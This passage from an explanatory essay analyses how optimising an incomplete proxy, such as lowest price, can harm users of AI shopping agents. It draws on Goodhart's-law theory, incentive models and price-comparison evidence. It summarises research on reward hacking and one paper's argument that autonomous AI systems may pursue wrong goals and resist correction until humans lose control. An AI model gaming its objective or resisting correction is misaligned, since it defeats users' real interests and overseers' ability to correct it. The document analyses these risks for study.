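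Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for goals without an upper limit, when the error is independent of true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, selecting for ever higher scores brings expected value back to the average. If the error's tail is light enough, expected value grows without limit. In the heavy-tailed case, a shopper would end up with an ordinary offer and a wasted search, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for it.

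The relative thickness of the two tails matters more than the thickness of either one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal has the thicker tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the extreme. A very wide search therefore improves a shopping agent's choices if the lowest prices usually belong to real bargains, such as good chargers in a clearance sale, and worsens them if those prices are usually errors.

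El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective an optimiser can safely be when the gap between measure and goal has a thick tail. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two, they advise against selecting more narrowly than the top 49%. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1%, roughly what an agent does when it takes the best of 100 offers, requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits apply to a bounded goal and would be too strict for many catalogues. In the paper's example where the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins only at about the top one in four million.

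Even when a measure correlates strongly with the goal across all options, the option that scores best can be far worse than the best one available. In the normal model, a correlation of 0.8 would give the agent 80% of the attainable gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a content recommender whose designers underestimate how addictive its suggestions are, and compared 100,000 versions of it. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across these versions, but the version with the best measured score had a true value of 986, while the highest true value available was 56,539.

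### Bad listings at the top of a price ranking

In a shop, a heavy tail can come from listings that are wrong. A seller may list a charging cable under "laptop charger", offer a counterfeit at a fraction of the real price, or type $4.50 for $45.00 and later cancel the order. Each scores very high for cheapness, so an agent that sorts by price will put it near the top.

Suppose genuine chargers cost $45 on average, with a standard deviation of $8, and their quality is unrelated to price. One listing in 200 is a $5 fake, which leaves the user $30 worse off than an average genuine charger would. The agent buys the cheapest offer it finds.

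| Offers compared | Chance of buying a fake | Average gain over a typical genuine charger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | −$0.15 |
| 10 | 5% | $10.24 |
| 17 | 8% | $10.73 |
| 100 | 39% | $0.33 |
| 1,000 | 99% | −$29.63 |

The agent does best with about 17 offers. By 100 it has lost almost all the benefit of searching, and at 1,000 it nearly always buys a fake. The slope test does not detect this, because br fitted across the whole catalogue, including fakes, is only about 0.19, far below the level at which the normal model predicts harm. A designer therefore needs to know both the slope across ordinary offers and which offers rank at the very top.

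The same thing can happen with measures other than price. Which?'s *Bogus bargain price claims on online marketplaces 'may be breaking the law'* compared the recommended retail prices that sellers listed for 20 products on each of four marketplaces with prices elsewhere online. Some recommended prices appeared significantly higher than what other shops charged. An agent that ranks by percentage discount would favour the sellers who inflate their recommended prices most.

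Even without fakes, the quality of cheap goods can be harder to predict than the quality of expensive ones. De Langhe, van Osselaer and colleagues, in *Fooled by Heteroscedastic Randomness*, point out that in some categories expensive brands are consistently good while cheap ones vary widely, and in others cheap brands are consistently poor while expensive ones vary. The normal model fits neither pattern, because its remainder e has the same spread at every price. In a category where cheap brands vary most, an agent that ranks by price buys the products whose quality is hardest to predict. This matters when a bad charger would harm the user more than an unusually good one would benefit them.

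In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a finite set of outcomes, each with a true value between 0 and 1, and a proxy that may disagree with true value on some fraction of them. They prove that if no outcome is perfect, a single disagreement can be enough for unlimited optimisation to end at the worst outcome. This happens when the proxy gives the worst outcome the top score. The theorem doesn't establish how often that occurs, but in a price ranking, bad listings are likely to be overrated in this way.

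Their other result is more encouraging for simple purchases. If several outcomes are perfect, the proxy can lead to the worst outcome only if it scores all of them wrongly, as well as the worst one. Forty dealers selling the same hinge at a fair price come close to this, if the score has a maximum and all forty reach it. A score that keeps rising as the price falls doesn't give this protection, because a fake can always outscore a genuine hinge by being cheaper.

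*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar turning point for AI agents in general and calls it Goldilocks' Law. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. With much less information, some proxy still improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but a designer still has to find it and work out how much to limit the agent's capabilities.

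### When the error depends on true value

The fakes drag the user far below the average offer, which the independent power-law gap never does. The difference is that the worst products have the largest errors in their favour. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and define four outcomes as selection on the measure becomes extreme:

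| Outcome | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It approaches its maximum, and a higher measure still indicates a higher goal. |
| Benign | It approaches its maximum, although the correlation among the top options falls to zero. |
| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum. |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum. |

Majka and El-Mhamdi define "strong" more narrowly than El-Mhamdi and Hoang did in 2024. When an independent power-law gap brings the user back to the average offer, El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call this strong because optimising becomes harmful along the way. Majka and El-Mhamdi would call it weak because the goal ends well above its minimum. Under either definition, the designer faces a stretch of harmful drift.

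Majka and El-Mhamdi first consider a goal and a gap that are both normally distributed and may be correlated. They find that the outcome is benign whenever the goal varies more than the gap. Applied to the cheapest-of-n calculation, their formula gives the same factor, 1 − br, but their condition becomes br < 0.5. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With r = 0.5 and b = 1.5, br is 0.75 and true value still rises, so the outcome is benign. With b = 3, the outcome is strong, and true value falls without limit even though no distribution in the model has a heavy tail. Light tails therefore protect the user only if the omitted attribute doesn't move too strongly against the score.

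In their other example, the gap is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the true value is small, as with a counterfeit. As the cut-off rises, the expected true value falls towards its minimum, which is zero in this example. Unexpectedly, it falls faster when the gap's tail is lighter. Doubling a high cut-off cuts the expected true value to about a quarter for one tail and to about a sixteenth for a lighter one. The rule that heavier tails are worse comes from models in which the gap is independent of the true value, and it can reverse when the two are dependent.

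Even a score that is right on average for offers of every quality can lead an agent to choose badly when it picks the highest-scoring offer. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which the score is exact for very good and very bad offers and noisy only for middling ones. As the agent compares more offers, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling offers whose scores are too high by chance, and the expected value of the chosen offer returns to the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the errors average zero and have the same variance whatever an offer's true value, but extreme errors are most likely for the worst offers. The expected value of the chosen offer then falls without limit. Correcting the scores statistically would help in these cases only if the correction accounted for how the errors vary with an offer's true value.

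### Does the argument about general-purpose AI apply to shopping?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. Developers cannot write down everything they want as a formula, and training only approximates the formula they do write, so a gap always remains between goal and measure. The measure leaves many dimensions of human preferences unconstrained, and Maier and colleagues argue that the gap can grow along any of them. They conclude that the strong form is a "plausible default". Because no one can express the true goal mathematically, no one can know the tail of the gap or locate the breaking point in advance. They expect that, without a limit, increasingly autonomous systems will pursue the wrong goals and resist correction until humans lose control of them.

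Having many unconstrained dimensions may not be enough to produce a heavy tail. The sum of many small, independent errors is close to normal, which is the mild case. A heavy tail needs at least one attribute that can go very wrong by itself, or errors that tend to occur together. Not knowing which form applies is a good reason for a developer to be cautious, but it doesn't make the strong form likely. Maier and colleagues also write about training, which changes the system itself, whereas a shopping agent with a fixed score chooses among products that already exist.

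Their assumptions hold less well for ordinary purchases. Users cannot write a formula for everything they want from a charger either, but they can usually tell later whether it met their needs, and laboratory tests can find some of the faults they cannot see. The loss from most bad purchases is also limited to the price and some trouble, although a faulty charger can start a fire. The assumptions fit better when an agent furnishes a home or chooses a gift, because many more things matter and the user may struggle to say which one went wrong.

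Before releasing a shopping agent, a designer can look for the point at which comparing more offers makes its choices unreliable, by running it with different numbers of offers and inspecting what it chooses. In the invented catalogue, twenty purchases with 10 offers each would turn up about one fake, and twenty with 100 offers each would turn up about eight. Checking listings at random works poorly by comparison, because a sample of 100 would contain no fakes 61% of the time. From the test purchases, the designer would learn to keep the search well below 100 offers or to filter out fakes first. This method works only for faults that an inspection can detect.

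## Estimating the loss from what the objective leaves out

The estimates so far assume that the offers already exist and the agent only chooses among them. In other cases, someone divides a fixed amount of time or money among attributes, so putting more into one leaves less for the others. A power-bank maker does this with a production budget, and an agent does it with the user's money when it buys a basket of goods. The loss from an incomplete objective can then be much larger, because optimisation takes resources away from whatever the objective omits.

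### Paying for the measurable task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the basic problem for employees. A worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for measured output. One example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics argue that teachers will then spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

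Suppose the employer can measure one task but not the other. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

rate = B₁ − s × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. s is how much effort the worker drops from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If an hour of test preparation is worth $10 to a school, an hour of other teaching is worth $15, and each extra hour of preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best bonus rate is $10 − 0.5 × $15 = $2.50 per hour. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the best rate is −$2, so any bonus does harm. When the two tasks help each other, s is negative and the bonus should be more than $10.

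This has the same form as the factor 1 − br for an agent that buys the cheapest offer. In both cases, the weight on a measured attribute should equal its own value minus the value of what it displaces. But r describes the current catalogue, while s describes how people respond to a reward, so a designer who finds no link between price and durability in today's listings can't conclude that sellers will maintain durability once agents reward them only for low prices.

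Holmstrom and Milgrom also use the model to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The homeowner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, and that the contractor can shift effort freely between the two. The contractor would then respond to any bonus for punctuality by putting all effort into speed. With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to favour either and will divide effort as the homeowner asks, so the fixed fee is best. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality, which they attribute to commercial buyers' ability to specify and check quality. They also concede that there is a simpler explanation, which is that homeowners change the design so often that a deadline clause would lapse.

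This suggests that a shopping agent can most safely select strongly on price and speed when it can check everything else that matters, as with a hinge that has an exact part number. The fixed fee has no close equivalent in shopping. It works because the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, whereas a seller the agent never picks earns nothing from that agent's users.

Nursing homes offer some evidence that firms respond as the model predicts. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) studied a policy that made the homes disclose certain quality scores. The reported scores improved and the unreported ones got worse. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the inputs that affect quality, which suggests that they moved effort from the unreported dimensions to the reported ones. Demand had also become sensitive to the reported scores,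 which gave the homes a reason to do this. A widely used shopping agent would give sellers a similar reason.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

Neth discussed proxies using the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). True value U rises with each of a state's L attributes, while the proxy rises with the J attributes it covers, where J < L. A function C represents resource use. It also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. The optimiser moves through possible states, and the proxy either reaches its highest possible value or grows without limit.

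Theorem 1, the result Neth discusses, is that every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound if this process settles on a single state. The proof depends on omitted attributes costing something, because the optimiser gains from cutting them only by spending what it saves. If a matt finish costs a maker the same as a glossy one, choosing the finish that users dislike frees no money for capacity, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that choice.

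Theorem 1 doesn't show how bad the final state is, but Theorem 2 does, under a more technical condition. The condition is that for every level of true value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Here that means roughly that no attribute can rise or fall forever while the state remains possible and worth at least u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level of true value, however low, complete optimisation of the proxy brings true value down to that level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

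The proof assumes that the set of states worth at least u is compact, so one of these states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimiser can raise the score further by cutting an omitted attribute and moving the freed resources to a counted one. The new state must be worth less than u, because it scores higher than every state worth u or more. Once the proxy score stays above that maximum, true value stays below u. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the set is not compact, there is a proxy and a path along which the proxy rises as far as possible while true value keeps returning to u or higher.

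The condition fails if a maker can always exchange one unit of durability for one unit of capacity and the user values both equally, because moving any amount of resources between them then makes no difference to the user. The condition usually holds when trade-offs get worse as they continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this through an attribute's sensitivity, which is how much true value rises per unit of resource spent on it. Optimisation goes wrong when the sensitivity of the counted attributes falls as they grow, while the omitted ones become scarcer and more valuable.

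The lower bound on an omitted attribute determines how large the loss can be. In the power-bank example, where durability could not fall below 0, maximising capacity gave a true value of 4.25. With a lower bound of −2, the true value would be 2.3, and with −10 it would be −5.7. Negative durability could represent a power bank that damages other things when it fails. If the product can do no worse than stop working, the loss is limited.

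### The content-recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to no more than 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The service starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high.

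In their simulation, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. To illustrate why, suppose that revenue and engagement quality both start at 2 and always rise together, while diversity and well-being share the remaining resources.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
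| Highest true value | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Gain used up | 6.8 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a unit of resource adds more than three times as much true value through revenue or engagement quality as through diversity or well-being, so the proxy covers the right attributes for a while. When all four reach 5, they are equally worth raising, and after that every gain in the proxy takes away more value from the user than it adds. Someone who watches only the proxy can't see this turning point, because the proxy keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under further assumptions, a designer can keep true value rising by updating the proxy as the value of raising each attribute changes.

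Choosing a different pair of attributes doesn't solve the problem. The paper reports that optimising any pair of the four eventually lowers true value below where it started, and with the numbers above every pair ends at 14.1. The loss is limited because the constraint uses squares, so pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. This makes the example milder than Theorem 2, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the theorem's conditions.

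### Whether the model fits shopping

Theorem 1 doesn't apply directly to an agent that chooses from a fixed set of products, and such an agent can sometimes keep the omitted attributes constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if optimisation leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, a gain in a well-built proxy is an equal gain in true value. They consider this hard to arrange in general, because the designer may not know what the omitted attributes are. A shopping agent comes close when it compares forty sellers of the same charger, since the charger's durability is the same whoever sells it, but return terms and the risk of a counterfeit still differ between sellers.

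When makers redesign their products to win the agent's ranking, true value can fall quickly. Suppose the highest-capacity power bank on the shelf has a capacity of 4 and a durability of 2, under the same production budget as before. In each round, a rival beats the current leader's capacity by 0.1, or by less if the budget doesn't allow that much.

| Leading product | Capacity | Durability | True value |
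|---|---|---|---|
| Today's shelf | 4.00 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| After one redesign | 4.10 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| After two | 4.20 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| After three | 4.25 | 0 | 4.2 |

The agent optimises equally hard in every row, since it always takes the product with the highest capacity. Over three rounds, capacity rises by 6% while true value falls by 29%. A test on today's catalogue would have measured only the first row.

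Whether a real market goes this way depends on how many buyers reward the same few attributes, and on whether worsening the others saves manufacturers money. *Monopolistic Competition when Price and Quality are not Perfectly Observable* (Dranove and Satterthwaite, 1992) models firms that choose both price and quality while consumers search with imperfect information. Better price information can raise welfare in this model, but it lowers welfare when price competition becomes so intense, relative to competition on quality, that firms choose quality far below the best level. An agent that reads every price but can't judge durability improves only price information, so it could produce this result. In *Competition for Attention* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2016), the cost of producing quality determines whether a market settles into competition on price or on quality, which suggests that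 the same agent could do harm in one product category and not in another.

A better agent can't fully protect a user from this effect. *Information gathering externalities for a multi-attribute good* (Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat, 2012) points out that customers' choices about which attributes to check affect what a firm invests in, and therefore what other customers can buy. If most agents check capacity and few check durability, someone whose agent checks both may find no durable power bank to buy.

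These results are theoretical, and there is little direct evidence that AI agents change product quality. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, note that retailers already edit their websites to appear in AI recommendations, but this changes the listing, not the product. In their model, quality is fixed and sellers respond to shopping agents only by changing prices. The agent values quality at the full amount each consumer would pay for it. With some product ranges, this weakens price competition, because shoppers who compare products themselves give too little weight to differences in quality. A race to cut quality is therefore a risk when agents ignore quality, and agents that count it could reverse the pressure.

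In *Alarms Grow Louder*, a commentary on the Chinese economy, Chen, Chua and Li (2025) link deals at "9.9 yuan with free shipping" to low trust and a rise in counterfeits. They do not measure quality, so their account shows only that observers blame price competition for its decline.

### The agent's own effort

Even on a fixed shelf, the agent has a limited resource of its own, which is the work it does before buying. It can spend that work on finding prices or on reading reviews for signs of early failure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents in this situation. They assume that behaviour depends partly on the evaluation score and partly on the designer's real goal, and λ is the weight on the score. For each dimension of quality they define a distortion index, the weight the agent acts on divided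 by the true weight:

- for a dimension that the score covers, D = λ × (score weight / true weight) + (1 − λ)
- for a dimension that it leaves out, D = 1 − λ

Dimensions that the objective omits always have the lowest index. Wang and Huang prove that these dimensions never get more effort than they should and that the final result is worse than the best possible one. They call this a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug.

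The proof doesn't show that the loss is large. Suppose a user cares equally about price, speed, fit and durability, and the score gives the first three their true weights but omits durability. With λ = 0.8, durability has an index of 0.2 and the others have 1. If the quality of the agent's work on each attribute grows with the square root of effort, durability gets 1.3% of the effort, when 25% would be best. Total value is still only 8% below the best possible, because the extra work on the other three attributes makes up for much of the value lost on durability. The loss would be far larger if neglecting durability could lead to a fire.

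Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds a dimension of quality to check. If half of all pairs interact, an agent with four tools has at least 7 dimensions, and an agent with twelve has at least 45. If testing grows only in proportion to the number of tools, it will cover a shrinking share of these dimensions. But the count gives every dimension equal weight, and a designer who tests the few that could cause the largest losses may still prevent most of the total loss.

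### Dividing a household budget

When an agent spends a fixed sum on several goods, a dollar for one is a dollar less for another, even if no seller reacts. A simple model shows how much the user loses when the agent misjudges what the goods are worth. Suppose the household's true value is

U = c₁ ln x₁ + c₂ ln x₂ + … + cₖ ln xₖ

where xⱼ is the amount of good j and cⱼ is how much the household values it. The logarithm means that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The best plan gives every good a share of the budget equal to its share of total value, pⱼ = cⱼ / (c₁ + … + cₖ). Prices affect how many units the money buys but not how to divide it. An agent that has only estimates follows the same rule and spends the estimated shares, qⱼ. Subtracting the true value of its plan from that of the best plan gives

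loss = (c₁ + … + cₖ) × [p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)]

The sum in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. It is zero when the two sets match and positive otherwise. If the agent's estimate of a good's share approaches zero while the true share does not, the divergence grows without limit.

In this model, the divergence can also be expressed in money, as the budget cut that would cause the same loss. A perfectly informed agent would do equally well with the original budget multiplied by e^(−divergence). For example, a household might have $1,000 to spend on food, toiletries and medicines, with true shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

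| Spending on food, toiletries and medicines | Divergence | Equivalent budget |
|---|---|---|
| $500, $300, $200 | 0 | $1,000 |
| $400, $400, $200 | 0.03 | $975 |
| $570, $380, $50 | 0.14 | $869 |
| $600, $390, $10 | 0.43 | $651 |

The last row uses estimated shares of 0.6 for food, 0.39 for toiletries and 0.01 for medicines. Food and toiletries contribute −0.09 and −0.08 to the divergence, small gains from having more of each, while medicines contribute 0.60. The agent in the second row misallocates $100 and the one in the last row $190, but the last row's loss, measured by divergence, is 17 times as large. A designer can therefore do more good by ensuring that no important category gets almost nothing than by refining the other estimates. Here, a rule that medicines get at least $50 would recover well over half of the loss.

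Overspending is less harmful than underspending. If the agent should have spent only $10 on medicines but spent $200, with the other figures also reversed, the loss would be 17% of the budget instead of 35%.

The logarithm is a strong assumption because it makes having none of a good infinitely bad. That may be close to the truth for food or an essential medicine, but a household can do without optional goods such as scented candles, so the model overestimates the loss when the objective omits them.

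### When choosing the top-ranked budget does harm

A loss compared with the best plan doesn't imply harmful drift, because the agent's top-ranked plan may still be better, on average, than the plans it ranks lower. Researchers tested this by drawing the true values and the agent's estimates at random, generating about 1,000 ways to divide a budget, and ranking them by estimated value. The parameter σ sets the typical size of the errors in the estimates. At σ = 1, an error of one standard deviation means the agent overvalues or undervalues a good by a factor of 2.7. At σ = 3, the factor is 20, as with the medicines in the last row of the table.

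At σ = 1, average true value rose up to the top of the ranking, so there was no harmful drift. At σ = 3, it rose until about the 950th place from the bottom, then fell sharply over roughly the top 50. In that case, taking a plan at the 95th percentile was better on average than taking the top one, which is an argument for agents that aim for a good enough result instead of the highest score.

The effect was stronger with larger errors, with fewer goods, and when the goods were closer to equal in true value. The result for the number of goods may come partly from the method. When there are many goods, nearly all random divisions of a budget are mediocre, so the best of 1,000 is still far from the plan with the highest estimated value. An agent that calculates that plan directly optimises harder than this, so the simulations may understate its risk.

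Even errors too small to cause harmful drift can be expensive. With many goods, the average divergence is about σ²/2. At σ = 0.5, an error of one standard deviation is a factor of 1.6, and the user loses the equivalent of about 12% of the budget.

An agent that knows how unreliable its estimates are can reduce the damage by moving those estimates closer together before it spends anything. Suppose σ = 3 and the true values of goods typically differ from their median by a factor of 2.7. If the agent's estimates for two goods differ by a factor of 20, it should treat the higher-rated good as only about 35% more valuable. This correction should prevent harmful drift if the agent is right about the size of its errors. It can't help with a good the agent has never heard of, because there is no estimate to correct.

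## Checking how sellers respond to the ranking: evidence from price comparison

Sellers on price-comparison websites have faced real rankings for more than 25 years, unlike the power-bank makers in the invented example, who cut durability to win a capacity ranking. These websites sort offers by one or two measurable attributes, as a simple shopping agent does. Some sellers have responded by making offers harder to compare or low advertised prices less informative, which is called obfuscation. Critics say sellers have also cut the quality of what they sell.

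### Pricewatch and the one-dollar memory module

In 2000, Pricewatch was a search engine popular with knowledgeable buyers of computer parts. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied the small retailers that sold through it. There were dozens of these retailers, and they did little or no advertising and got most of their customers from the site. A shopper chose a category, such as 128MB PC100 memory modules, and saw a list of offers sorted from cheapest to most expensive.

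Every offer in the category was supposed to have a capacity of 128MB and a speed of PC100, which has to match the computer's processor and motherboard. An agent that filtered the offers for compatibility would therefore have let nearly all of them through and chosen among them on price. The offers still differed in module quality, warranty and return terms.

At first Pricewatch sorted by item price alone, and sellers moved part of the price into shipping fees. Some listed a memory module at $1 and added a $40 "shipping and handling" fee at checkout. Pricewatch then required every seller of memory modules to offer ground shipping for no more than $11, and it added a column for the shipping charge. Many sellers charged exactly $11. One said on its website that it packed ground orders at lower priority and that they might take two weeks to arrive.

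Later the site made sellers report their shipping charges and sorted by the total of price and shipping. Ellison and Ellison thought this appeared to work, but only for buyers content with ground shipping. One retailer, Tufshop, charged $15.91 extra for three-day delivery and $45.96 extra for next-day delivery, although the faster deliveries cost it only about $4 and $20 more than ground shipping. The corrected ranking therefore still used the wrong total for a user who needed a part the next day.

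Sellers also attached poor terms to cheap products, such as no warranty and a 20% restocking fee on returns. The cheap modules in this category averaged about $67 at the shops that Ellison and Ellison tracked, so the fee would have been about $13. For a buyer with a 10% chance of returning the module, the expected cost of the fee would have been $1.34. The twelve cheapest offers were within $7 of each other on average, so that cost would have matched the price difference between offers about two places apart on the list.

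Some sellers cut costs by selling a lower-quality product. In the processor categories, every offer on the first few pages was for a chip without a fan. An experienced installer can attach a fan in less than a minute, but a novice may snap off a pin and ruin a $200 chip. Ellison and Ellison also heard that most of the cheap memory modules at the top of the lists were much more likely to cause problems than modules that sometimes cost only $1 or $2 more wholesale. The retailer that supplied their data occasionally shipped the better module to customers who had ordered the cheap one, without telling them, because the saving did not justify the trouble of returns.

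### What a place on the list was worth

A dollar mattered this much because sales depended strongly on rank. Ellison and Ellison recorded Pricewatch's lowest prices every hour from May 2000 to May 2001. They matched these prices with daily sales and wholesale costs from one firm that ran two websites, each selling a low-, a medium- and a high-quality module in four categories. Falling from first to seventh place cut a website's sales of low-quality 128MB PC100 modules by 83%. By the same estimate, falling from third to fifth would cut them by about 40%, though the prices at those ranks typically differed by only about a dollar.

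The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. It was −24.9 for these modules and ranged from −17.4 to −33.1 across the four categories. At −20, a seller that raises its price by 1% loses about a fifth of its sales. Sales were most sensitive to price near the top of the list. In a supplement to the paper, Ellison and Ellison (2007) put the elasticity at −58.0 for a seller between second and third place and at −16.7 for one in ninth.

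The cheap module also brought in customers for the better ones. When it fell from first to seventh place, sales of medium-quality modules fell by 66% and sales of high-quality ones by 51%, even when their prices stayed the same. Ellison and Ellison conclude that many people who wanted a better module used the list of cheap ones to choose which shops to visit.

The firm's two websites sold identical products, which made it possible to test this explanation. Customers tended to buy better modules from whichever site had the cheaper low-quality module, though they would have had no reason to do so if they had known every price. The rank of the low-quality module influenced their choice of site about as much as the price of the module they were buying.

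### How add-ons kept markups up

With demand this sensitive to price, the standard rule for a firm with one product predicts markups of 3% to 6% of the sale price. The firm's average was about 12%, and nearly all of its profit came from the better modules:

| Category | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality | All modules | Predicted from demand alone | Predicted with add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
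| 128MB PC100 | −0.7% | 17.3% | 27.3% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| 128MB PC133 | −2.5% | 15.6% | 26.9% | 11.5% | 3.6% | 12.8% |
| 256MB PC100 | 4.3% | 16.2% | 24.3% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| 256MB PC133 | 2.9% | 19.9% | 24.9% | 15.8% | 4.7% | 11.4% |

The last column comes from Glenn Ellison's 2005 model of add-on pricing. Two shops post the price of a basic product on a comparison site, and shoppers learn the price of an upgrade only by visiting a shop. If each visit takes effort worth $2, a shop can charge a shopper already on its site $1 more for the upgrade than its rival does, because saving $1 does not justify another visit. The rival can do the same, so both upgrade prices rise until they reach what a monopolist would charge.

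High upgrade prices alone do not raise profits. If half of all customers always upgraded, each shop would cut its basic price to attract more of them, below cost if necessary, and competition would pass the profit on to buyers. Shops can keep the profit because a price cut mostly attracts the people who care most about price, who are the least likely to upgrade. When one of the firm's websites was first on a list of 256MB modules, 63% of the modules it sold were low-quality, compared with 35% when one was in tenth place.

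Suppose a shop loses $1 on each cheap module and makes $20 on each better one. With those shares, it earns $6.77 per customer in first place and $12.65 in tenth. First place brings more customers, but each earns the shop about half as much, so it has less reason to cut its price further. Ellison adds in *Add-ons as an Obfuscation Strategy on the Internet* that customers' mistakes lead to higher prices. Tufshop's order page, for example, had several upgrades already selected, which buyers had to find and untick.

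Buyers still got much of the benefit of price competition. The average markup on a 128MB module was about $5 to $10, and the cheap ones sold for roughly what they cost the retailer. These figures come from a single firm and omit how often its modules failed, so they cannot show whether a different ranking would have been better for buyers. But a retailer had little chance of opting out. Ellison and Ellison point out that a decent module sold at a fair price on reasonable terms would have been listed below dozens of cheaper offers.

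### Fees that appear at checkout

Fees added at checkout affect buyers even when the total is only a few clicks away. In *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2021), Thomas Blake, Sarah Moshary, Kane Sweeney and Steven Tadelis describe a 2015 experiment on the ticket-resale site StubHub. The site randomly assigned visitors to see either the full price from the start or a lower price with fees added at checkout. Those who saw the fees only at checkout spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to buy. They also chose better and more expensive seats, and sellers responded to the less visible fees by listing better tickets.

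An agent avoids this problem if it gets a total from every seller. If it first shortlists ten offers by displayed price and only then compares totals, it may never consider a seller whose displayed price already included every fee.

Since May 12, 2025, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include compulsory fees in the prices they advertise. The rule doesn't cover ordinary retail goods, and it lets sellers leave out taxes and shipping. Extending it to all shops would not have fixed the problem De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found, because taxes and shipping were the two charges that most often hid the total from their test client.

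British law has gone further since April 6, 2025, when the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act began requiring traders in most consumer markets to include all unavoidable fees, taxes and charges in the advertised price. A trader that cannot calculate the total in advance must explain how it will do so. The total can exclude optional delivery charges, so an agent still has to add the charge for any delivery its user needs.

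### The dispute over hollowing out in insurance

Once prices are comparable, a seller can still win on price by offering less. The processors at the top of Pricewatch's list came without a fan, and a rule about fees would not have changed that. Hollowing out is a fall in product quality caused by competition focused too narrowly on price, and the longest argument about it concerns British insurance. Which?'s *House of Lords inquiry on the consumer insurance market* points out that insurance quality is hard to judge because buyers cannot accurately assess their own risks and do not expect to use the product.

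About a third of the 26.6 million car insurance policies written in 2013 came through comparison sites. In its 2014 review, *Price comparison websites in the general insurance sector*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the market, worried that a focus on headline price and brand could distract buyers from cover and terms. It also found that some people wrongly believed the site had assessed whether a policy suited them. The FCA now labels the review historical, but users of a shopping agent could easily make the same mistake, since the agent asks them what they want.

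Three years later, Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, looked for evidence of the decline itself. Its *Digital comparison tools* (2017) concluded that in general the evidence did not suggest harmful hollowing out, but found potential problems with how sites presented the excess, the part of a claim that the customer pays. If one policy costs £20 less than another but has an excess £350 higher, a ranking by price puts it first for everyone, although it is the better deal only for someone whose chance of claiming is below about 6%.

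Fairer Finance, a consumer group that publishes its own insurance ratings, objected to the CMA's method on the day the findings came out. According to its *The search for insurance quality goes on* (2017), the CMA compared claims by people who bought through comparison sites with claims by people who bought directly from insurers, and found no significant difference. Fairer Finance argued that hollowing out had affected both groups' policies, and that only a record of policy features over time could reveal it.

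This objection is sound, but it does not prove that policies got worse. The CMA's comparison would find no difference between the groups if price competition had lowered the quality of every policy equally, or if quality had not changed. The same limit applies to newer, early findings from the FCA. Kenning (2026) reports in *FCA finds no claims gap between home, travel sales channels* that no sales channel had better or worse claims outcomes for home and travel insurance. Both results suggest that buyers do no worse by using a comparison site, but they do not show whether quality has fallen across the whole market.

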